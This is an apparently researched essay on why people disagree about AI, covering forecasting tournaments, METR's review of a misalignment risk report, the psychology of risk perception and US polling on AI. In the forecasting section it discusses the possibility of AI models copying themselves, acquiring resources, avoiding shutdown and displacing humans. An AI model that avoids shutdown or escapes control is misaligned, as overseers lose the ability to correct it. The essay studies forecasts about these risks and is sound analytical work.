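The question most likely to bring the two groups closer to agreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

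A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while a "no" would lower the median concerned forecast from 25% to about 23%. Both groups thought "no" more likely, so most of the expected convergence would come from concerned people lowering their forecasts slightly. For a typical pair, the answer would close about 5% of the initial 22.7-point gap.

For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned forecast would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's would not change. The median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more.

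This may partly be loyalty to a group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

The median person in either group gave no weight to several popular talking points, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 or whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely and eight would think it less likely. Some saw such growth as a sign that dangerous AI is close, and others as a sign that people can control powerful AI.

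### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues first asked whether the groups had simply misunderstood each other, and found moderate evidence that they had not. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other group had made.

A reader pointed out an important exception in a comment under the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online. When the sceptics summarised the concerned case, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They did so even though their own first argument was its mirror image, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

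If extinction requires five independent failures, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3%, and the same is true of survival if it requires five independent successes. One concerned participant called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Neither calculation helps until the two sides agree on what happens if nobody does anything special, and the project doesn't seem to have reached that agreement.

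Even the best crux closed little of the gap, so different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Expectations about later centuries explained more. Both groups expected very capable AI. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group's was 88%. The groups differed over how soon such systems would take control of events and whether the systems would have any reason to kill everyone. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

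The table gives each group's median forecast for when AI would first cause a very bad outcome, meaning extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or typical well-being below 4 out of 10. The columns don't add up to 100% because the researchers took each median separately.

| Very bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
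| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts were fairly close. This shouldn't count for too much, because there is no evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead, and many participants said so. But it shows how misleading the word "sceptic" can be. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies.

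The last explanation is that the groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived, and they doubted that past rates of change were a good predictor of future ones.

One commenter on the institute's post suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. This commenter also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history. The need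 for theory explains why the concerned group's arguments were long, but it doesn't make them stronger. How much the superforecasters' doubts should count depends on their record on AI in particular.

### Counting premises

In their study of the Lex Fridman podcast, Truong and colleagues found that pessimists used slightly longer arguments, with an average of 5.85 premises behind each pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 behind each optimistic one.

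A higher count of premises doesn't show that pessimists reason better. If an argument needs all its premises, each additional one makes it weaker. Five independent premises that are each 90% likely are all true 59% of the time, and six are all true 53% of the time. An extra premise helps if it is a separate reason for the same conclusion, but the count doesn't distinguish separate reasons from required premises. It also includes unstated premises that the language models filled in, so an argument with many gaps can have a high count.

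### How the wording changes the number

Forecasts also depend on how the outcome is defined. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about existential catastrophe, the concerned group's median forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics'. When they asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, a 32-fold difference. Some sceptics could imagine billions of deaths but thought it very hard to kill the last few million people.

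Two forecasts on nearly the same question can give opposite impressions of which group expects more regulation. In a ten-minute forecast, participants estimated the chance that the United States would be implementing at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. The median was 65% for the concerned group and 15% for the sceptics. An hour-long forecast asked about at least five of the same twelve policies by the end of 2030. The concerned median fell to 36%, as expected for a harder condition, but the sceptical median rose to 50%. The extra time and the news between the two forecasts may explain more of these changes than the wording does.

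Time also affected participants' forecasts of what would happen if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%. After an hour it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

A different problem is that people who quote a single probability of doom may mean either how confident they are that it will happen or whether it could happen. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One face has a star, three might have one, and two have none. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up might reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. The gap comes from ignorance about the die,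 and CSET considers ignorance the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk. A forecaster can report both figures, the lower as "belief" and the higher as "plausibility".

### What had come true by 2026

Of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI test results.

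| AI result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would reach the Olympiad gold medal standard was 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

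This weakens the argument that the concerned group should have deferred to superforecasters because of their records, but it doesn't establish that the specialists are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change. Specialists also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

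Capability sceptics have the worst record on what AI can do. Anyone who said it could not do hard mathematics was wrong. In the 2023 project, the sceptics put the chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. According to *Live Science*'s *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in 88 hours, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026.

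The participants themselves expected that a result like this would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. The median concerned participant expected to put the probability at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it did not. Even a large failure of one kind of pessimism is therefore very little evidence for or against another kind.

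Claims that AI could not manage long software tasks have also failed. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, the figure was up to 27 hours, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). But METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. A capability sceptic who says that AI is unreliable, as Timnit Gebru does, can accept the 27-hour figure and still object that models fail half the time on tasks of that length.

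Present-harm critics make fewer forecasts because most of their claims are about what is already happening. Checking a claim that a hiring program rejects qualified women requires an audit of the program, and the Olympiad medal and the Navier–Stokes proof are irrelevant to it. Some of these critics also predict that a harm will grow, and those predictions should include a date and a number, as any other forecast should.

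Nobody can score the risk pessimists' main forecast yet. The best available evidence on present danger is METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR thought this was probably correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

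This review does not support the claim that the models of mid-2026 were already likely to cause a catastrophe. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about later systems, and for those systems, the reason the risk was judged low matters more than the verdict. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, the verdict will become less reassuring as they improve, unless safeguards improve too.

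Optimistic forecasts have a mixed record. People who expected AI's abilities to progress rapidly were closer to the truth than those who didn't, but many of them were pessimistic about its risks, so enthusiasts can't claim all the credit. Forecasts of AI's benefits have been less accurate where anyone has measured the results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This supports forecasts that programmers would produce more code, but not forecasts that finished products would increase as much.

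Other optimistic forecasts are not due yet. In February 2023 the technology executive Adam D'Angelo bet that AI would start to raise American economic growth within four years, or by February 2027, for example from 2% to 3%. His forecast is better than most because it has a figure and a date, though economists may still argue about how much of any growth came from AI.

### What a resignation adds

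The shares Coxon gave up are evidence that he is sincere, but they don't make his forecast more accurate. His resignation therefore isn't part of his forecasting record, though people sometimes treat resignations that way.

Resignations also don't neatly separate the employees who are afraid from those who aren't. Hubinger says he shares the fear, but he stayed. The two men evidently disagree about whether someone inside the company can do any good, and counting resignations to measure how many employees are worried misses everyone in Hubinger's position.

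Employees who leave and speak publicly are also unrepresentative. Suppose 2,000 people at a company estimate the chance of disaster, and their average of 5% is correct. A few will have estimates of 40% or more just because opinions vary, and they are the most likely to leave and write about it. But people who find the work too dangerous may never apply, which would make the average inside the company too low. A single departure is less informative than how many people have left, how that compares with similar companies, and whether they describe the same problem independently.

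The same caution applies when optimists make sacrifices for their beliefs. A professor who gives up a secure post to start an AI company almost certainly believes in it, but the founders of most failed companies believed in theirs too.

A resignation probably persuades mainly those who already trust the person resigning. Similarly, the concerned group would have followed alignment researchers, while the sceptics would have ignored them. A resignation would mean more to a sceptic if the person had previously dismissed the danger and could explain what changed their mind. Coxon can make his warning easier to judge by putting a probability on it and naming something he expects to see by the end of 2027 if he is right.

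## How opinions about a technology sort into two camps

Most people who are for or against AI hold a collection of separate judgements, about whether chatbots help pupils learn, whether data centres use too much power, or whether a machine can make art, and have never made a forecast that anyone could score. These questions have little to do with one another. If ten such questions each divided people evenly, and the answers were unrelated, only about 1 person in 500 would take the same side on all ten. Real opinions line up much more than that. In the moralisation surveys, for example, people who objected to AI art also tended to object to AI lawyers. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this pattern, and what to look for in an argument depends on the explanation.

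### One feeling behind two judgements

A car's benefit, such as getting someone to work, is separate from its risk of crashing. Among legal products, the riskier ones should if anything be more useful, since governments tend to ban products that are both dangerous and useless. But in 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the riskier people thought a technology was, the less useful they thought it was, and that this link depended on whether they liked it. People seemed to derive both judgements from one overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut now known as the affect heuristic.

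*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments testing whether people use feeling as a shortcut when they judge risks and benefits. If so, people in a hurry should rely on it more. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, and about half the students had only five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07, so students with time to think who rated drinking as riskier did not tend to rate its benefits lower.

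In the second experiment, American students each read about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned any benefits. Students who read that a technology had high benefits likewise tended to lower their rating of its risk.

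The text moved the judgement it was about in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other judgement moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology was risky lowered people's rating of its benefit by about 1 point out of 10, and reading that it was safe raised that rating by 0.74. Reading that it was beneficial lowered their rating of its risk by 0.62, but reading that it had little benefit did not raise that rating. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may sense that useless technologies are rarely very risky, because nobody would put up with a technology that was both.

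They also point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling causes the effect. Some of it could be ordinary inference. A reader who learns that nuclear plants rarely have accidents might reasonably conclude that they also have the benefit of supplying power more dependably.

### Risk and benefit in opinions about AI

The same pattern appears in opinions about AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024; final journal version 2025) reports a survey of 1,100 Germans. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, for risk, benefit and overall value. One statement was "AI raises living standards." The statements that people rated as riskier tended to get lower ratings for benefit (a correlation of −0.52).

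A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), compared individuals instead of statements and added 119 academics who work on AI. The correlation between how much risk and how much benefit a person saw in AI was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the academics.

A simple model gives an idea of what these numbers could mean. Suppose that a person's benefit rating is a considered view plus a general feeling about AI, that their risk rating is another considered view minus the same feeling, and that the two considered views are unrelated and vary equally. Then

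correlation = −*F* / (*F* + *C*),

where *F* is the variation between people in the feeling and *C* is the variation in each considered view. On these assumptions, the feeling would account for 64% of the differences between people's ratings among the public and 30% among the academics.

Both figures are probably too high. Someone whose 15 random statements included "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI decides about our death" would report a lot of risk and little benefit however they felt about AI. This problem affects both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Knowledge might explain it, but so might recruitment, since the researchers found many of the academics through their own contacts.

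Respondents could also judge risk and benefit separately. They rated AI that makes valuable works of art among the three safest of the 71 ideas and among the three least useful. A feeling for or against AI can't by itself produce that answer. Overall opinion was about twice as closely tied to perceived benefit as to perceived risk among the public, and about three times as closely among the academics. This fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that people who accept a use of AI and people who reject it mostly agree about its risks and disagree about its benefits.

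People in a debate show the affect heuristic when they draw a conclusion about benefits from a fact about harms, or the reverse. A critic learns that a chatbot uses more electricity than she thought and becomes surer that it can't teach algebra. An enthusiast hears that AI has helped to find a drug and decides that worries about electricity are exaggerated. One test is to ask either of them to name a use of AI that is both very useful and very dangerous. Many risk pessimists would find this easy, because they expect the same systems to be able to cure diseases and to kill everyone. Even if their forecast is wrong, the affect heuristic probably doesn't explain it.

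### The nanotechnology experiment

The affect heuristic explains why one person's judgements agree with each other, but not why whole groups share a feeling. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues attribute shared feelings to what they call cultural cognition. According to *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, cultural values are "cognitively prior to facts" in public conflicts over risk. People credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether it suits their view of how society should be organised. Someone who prizes free enterprise will be slow to accept that an industry is dangerous, because that would justify restricting it.

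In December 2006 Kahan's team tested this on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. It was a good subject because over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The team published the results in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a working paper by Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), gives a fuller account.

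About 1,850 Americans answered questions that placed them on two scales. "Hierarchs" are more comfortable than "egalitarians" with differences of rank, and "individualists" want people to look after themselves more than "communitarians" do. Around 1,500 participants then read a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about its possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

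| Group | Definition only | Benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Given the information, hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so, by 0.16 each. This is equivalent to 16 in every 100 people in each group moving one step along the scale. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the average hardly changed, and a pollster who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the information had no effect.

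Among the few people who already knew about nanotechnology, 81% said its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Many people had therefore expected the public to warm to the technology as it learned more. Braman and colleagues doubted that knowledge was the cause, because people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. More likely, a certain kind of person both dislikes worrying about risks and likes reading about inventions.

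The experiment is clever, but its result is modest. The group that read the two paragraphs averaged fewer than 90 people for each of the four worldviews. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. The hierarchy scale on its own was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Democrats and Republicans did not diverge significantly, while the gap between white and Black participants widened by 0.39, more than the 0.32 by which the two main worldviews moved relative to each other. No one seems to have published a direct replication. Other researchers have had mixed results testing Kahan's related claim that people who are good with numbers are the most biased when they interpret politically charged data.

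Participants may also have weighed the same facts differently. They were asked whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, which calls for a value judgement. The paragraph on risks mentioned invisible monitoring devices, so two people could believe everything in both paragraphs and still answer differently because one cares more about privacy. The experiment shows that people's values affect their verdicts on a new technology, but it doesn't show that they misjudged the facts.

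One sign that an opinion about AI may be a social signal is that a listener could have guessed it from the speaker's opinions on guns and taxes. Another is that two people on opposite sides read the same balanced report and each becomes more confident. Either can happen for good reasons, so it helps to ask them which sentence in the report persuaded them.

### How nuclear power acquired its sides

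Few people work out for themselves what their values imply about a nuclear reactor. They rely on cues about what people like them think, so somebody has to take a position first.

Opinions about nuclear power took decades to sort into two camps. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American television news, news magazines, cartoonists and columnists had presented nuclear power since 1945. They looked for frames, the central ideas that define an issue for an audience. Until about 1970, the frame of nuclear power as progress had almost no competition. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the press paid very little attention.

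In the 1970s, organised opponents supplied other frames. Friends of the Earth presented choosing nuclear power over solar energy and conservation as a mistake. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader presented nuclear power as a business whose managers answered to nobody. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, journalists used the hostile frames that were already available.

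The comparison between the two accidents is imperfect, because at Three Mile Island the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, which would have been news in any decade. Gamson and Modigliani also treated media coverage and public opinion as developing side by side, and did not claim that one simply caused the other.

The physics of nuclear power evidently didn't determine which side a group took. In the 1960s the leaders of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, accepted a plan for a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon in California, but in 1974 the club came out against nuclear power. In France the Communist Party supported it.

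Experiments give better evidence that cues change people's opinions. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed a harsh policy when told that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one when told that Republicans did. Most said they had based their opinion on the policy's content.

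Kahan and colleagues later gave people arguments for and against vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. They attributed the arguments to invented experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. Participants with different values disagreed more when each expert took the expected side, and less when the experts swapped sides.

In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Diehl argues that social media strengthens cues about AI, because a scathing or gushing post gets replies both from friends who want to show they agree and from angry opponents. That is plausible, though the essay offers no data.

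A person is following group cues if his opinion changes as soon as a leader's does, without any new argument. Another test is to present a proposal without its author's name. If someone likes a proposal for licensing AI companies until he learns which senator wrote it, he was judging the senator. This can be sensible, since a person with no time to read the bill may do well to trust a politician who usually shares his aims. But then his opinion shouldn't count as an independent assessment of the proposal.

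### Confidence about genetically modified food

People who take their opinion from a group may feel as sure of it as if they had studied the subject. In surveys published in 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people in the United States, France and Germany how well they understood GM food, then gave them a true-or-false quiz on science and genetics. The more extreme someone's opposition to GM food was, the better they thought they understood it and the lower they scored on the quiz. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, where opinions followed politics more closely.

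This result is popular with people who like GM food, but it has limits. The quiz covered general science. A farmer who objects to GM seed because of patents and weedkillers may know a great deal about both, but the quiz didn't measure that knowledge. Nearly everyone in the surveys was at least slightly opposed, so there were few strong supporters whose confidence could be compared with that of strong opponents. A 2023 British study led by Cristina Fonseca included both extremes. People with strongly positive and strongly negative attitudes to genetics both rated their own understanding highly, but the supporters' confidence was better founded, since they did well on the test. Another 2023 study, led by Simone Lackner, found that overconfidence was greatest among people with a middling amount of scientific knowledge, not among those with the least.

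Supporters and opponents of GM crops both appeal to group loyalty. In *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization*, Waldhof (2023) sorted the moral appeals in official German position papers on GM crops. Appeals to loyalty, which in the theory Waldhof used means standing by one's group, were by far the most common, and supporters made them even more often than opponents. Opponents appealed more to sanctity, the idea that some things should stay pure, and supporters more to authority, fairness and liberty.

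The equivalent test for AI is to ask a confident speaker how the technology works. An opponent who is certain that a chatbot copies its answers from a database has probably picked up the phrase from their own side, and so has an enthusiast who is certain that it reasons exactly as people do. A speaker's confidence deserves more respect if they can explain what a model learns during training and how anyone knows this. The questions should cover whatever the opinion rests on, which for an illustrator may be copyright law rather than computing.

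### AI as a rival to human identity

Unlike nuclear power and GM crops, AI does things that many people consider distinctively human, such as writing poems. Some psychologists believe this draws people into a different kind of camp, one of humans against machines.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a poster at a psychology conference in May, reports ten studies of zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI, meaning beliefs that whatever one side gains, the other loses. According to Wang, these beliefs make people averse to AI by making it seem a threat to human identity. People defend themselves by denying that AI is competent and by refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was better than people at a task and when humans and AI both did it. It was weaker when the task was dangerous, presumably because few people feel diminished when a machine does dangerous work. The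 published abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of people's opposition to AI these beliefs explain.

Another experiment casts some doubt on the role of identity. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people a short video, attributed either to AI or to a human, with or without the kind of mistakes that AI makes. People felt worse about the video when it was attributed to AI, while the mistakes made no detectable difference. Feeling worse was linked to being less willing to use AI, but the only reliable link was through anxiety about dealing with AI, similar to the unease people feel about meeting members of an unfamiliar group, and not through a sense of threat to human identity or to jobs and resources. With about 35 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. It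 also measured all these feelings at the same time, so it can't establish which led to which.

It isn't clear that "human" is the group people have in mind. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in January, in which 600 people will divide paid tasks between human workers and AI models, some of which lean towards one American party or the other. If a Democrat gives more work to a Democratic-leaning model than to a Republican person, party will have mattered more to that Democrat than whether the worker is human.

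A zero-sum belief may also be correct. A magazine that needs one cover picture will either buy it from an illustrator or generate it with AI, so an illustrator who sees AI as a rival for that commission is right. The belief is more doubtful when nothing scarce is at stake, as when someone feels that a machine's proof of a theorem makes human mathematicians less intelligent.

The sign of a threatened identity is that the person changes their standard after a machine meets it. For example, someone says that real intelligence means doing original mathematics, and after a machine has done some, says that mathematics was only ever symbol-pushing. A listener can check for this by asking for the standard in advance and writing it down. Enthusiasts who base their identity on being ahead of the times also change their standards, but they may do it to deny human competence, insisting that a translator's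 or a nurse's skill was never worth much.

### When the critics are right

Sorting opinions into camps can easily become a way of not listening to them. People who want a technology to go ahead often tell its opponents that the debate has become "polarised", or that they are being emotional or tribal. Diehl argues that the backlash against AI is mostly deserved, because the public has recently lived through social media, cryptocurrency scams and the gig economy, and because AI companies used artists' work without asking. On that view, a bad feeling about the industry reflects experience, and it would be odd to ignore it. Diehl also thinks critics overstate their case when they say AI has no uses.

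Leaded petrol is an instructive example. In the early 1920s, General Motors and its partners found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run better. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, where an executive described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. A committee of experts then found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study.

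Henderson was right. The United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, as it was being phased out, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters.

In 1925, someone following the debate over leaded gasoline could have correctly said that opinion was splitting into two camps, that each framed the issue differently, and that feelings were running high. Those observations would not have helped predict what lead does to children. The moderate position, which was to keep selling leaded gasoline while studying it, was wrong.

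The mechanisms that sort people into camps can operate on a true belief or a false one. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research on GM crops and found no convincing evidence that the ones on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary crops, though they took seriously the problem of weeds that had become resistant to weedkiller. Knowing how people were sorted helps show how many of them formed their opinions separately. If a million people oppose AI tutors because they all took the same cue, the case against AI tutors is as strong as the evidence behind that cue.

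### Technologies that never split the public

Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could divide the public as nuclear power had. So far it hasn't. Manufacturers put nanomaterials in sunscreens and sports equipment, and hardly anyone has a political opinion about the technology. The experiment showed that the public could divide over nanotechnology, but no party or large movement took it up as a cause.

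Kahan later made a closer comparison between two vaccines. Hepatitis B, like HPV, is a virus that can spread through sex and cause cancer. American health authorities recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B in 1991, and most states came to require the vaccine, with little controversy. The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, for girls only, and its manufacturer lobbied states to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Parents had typically heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their child's doctor, while many heard about the HPV vaccine from politicians arguing on the news.

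Genetic engineering divided people over food much more than over medicine. Since 1982 people with diabetes have injected insulin made by modified bacteria, and few have objected. The benefit is obvious and goes to the person who bears the risk, the bacteria stay in a factory, and the insulin doesn't conflict with anyone's ideas about food. But even this insulin met resistance in Germany, where the Green Party was fighting genetic engineering in general and opponents delayed a factory for making it by years.

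These few cases were picked with hindsight, and they differ in more than one way. They suggest that whether opinion splits into camps may depend on who introduces a technology to the public, and on whether people can see what it does for them before anyone tells them which side they are on. AI is hard to place on either factor. Many people first met it by trying a chatbot, much as they once tried a mobile phone, and could judge for themselves whether it helped. But they also constantly hear about it from executives, politicians and campaigners, who have already taken sides.

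## Measuring how divided the public is over AI

Polls can show how much AI has divided the public so far, but readers can seldom tell from a headline about a poll whether the public is split or mostly leans the same way.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked almost the same question since 2021. The question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of American adults said they were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

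### A lean or a split

To separate the lean from the split, score "more concerned" as −1, "equally" as 0 and "more excited" as 1. The mean then shows which way the public leans. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows how far apart people are. About 2% of people gave no answer, so the sums are out of 98:

mean = (9 − 52) / 98 = −0.44

variance = (9 + 52) / 98 − (−0.44)² = 0.43

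A public with 45% at each end and 10% in the middle would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.90. The highest possible variance is 1, when half the people are at each end. Americans lean clearly towards concern, and the variance of their answers is less than half that of the hypothetical 45/10/45 public.

The further the public leans to one side, the lower the maximum possible variance. With a mean of −0.44, the variance could be anything from 0.25, if nobody were mainly excited, to 0.81, if nobody were in the middle. The actual variance is about a third of the way up that range.

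The same calculation for each year of Pew's survey gives a result that few headlines would suggest.

| Year | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| 2022 | −0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2023 | −0.43 | 0.45 |
| 2024 | −0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2025 | −0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2026 | −0.44 | 0.43 |

Americans have become more negative about AI and slightly less divided over it. Most of the change in mood came between 2022 and 2023, and most of the people who changed their views went from being excited or in the middle to being concerned.

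The gap between younger and older adults has also narrowed. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%.

The calculation can't show how strongly anyone feels because it relies on only three answers. Someone who is both thrilled and terrified scores 0, the same as someone who has barely thought about AI.

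### What the wording changes

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five recent surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive.

The size of the positive group varied widely, though, depending largely on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. It was 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% more harm. In an October survey by the polling firm Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad.

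If the Ipsos answers are scored −1 and 1, the variance is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. This doesn't show that people hold strong views, because a question with no middle answer always produces a variance near 1 when the two sides are roughly equal. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) includes more detailed answers. Of the 57% of Americans who called AI bad, 17% of Americans called it "extremely bad", while of the 42% who called it good, only 2% of Americans called it "extremely good". The remaining 40% on each side chose a milder answer, so four in five Americans are not at either extreme. Nearly all of those who are at an extreme called AI "extremely bad".

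Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. A month later, 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about something they consider unlikely. Neither poll measured how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. Quinnipiac also made concern the easy answer by starting its question with how concerned people were.

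Most Americans (64%) also think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Risk pessimists would agree, but so might an enthusiast who wants schools to have time to adapt. A capability sceptic might disagree because they think AI is barely developing. The result is useful for writing laws about the pace of development, but it doesn't show who is for or against AI.

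Which generation appears gloomier about AI can vary between surveys. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be mainly concerned. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Perhaps older people worry more about AI in daily life while younger people think worse of its effect on society, but neither question alone is enough to support a theory about generations.

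### How the parties swapped places

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned. In June 2026 the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

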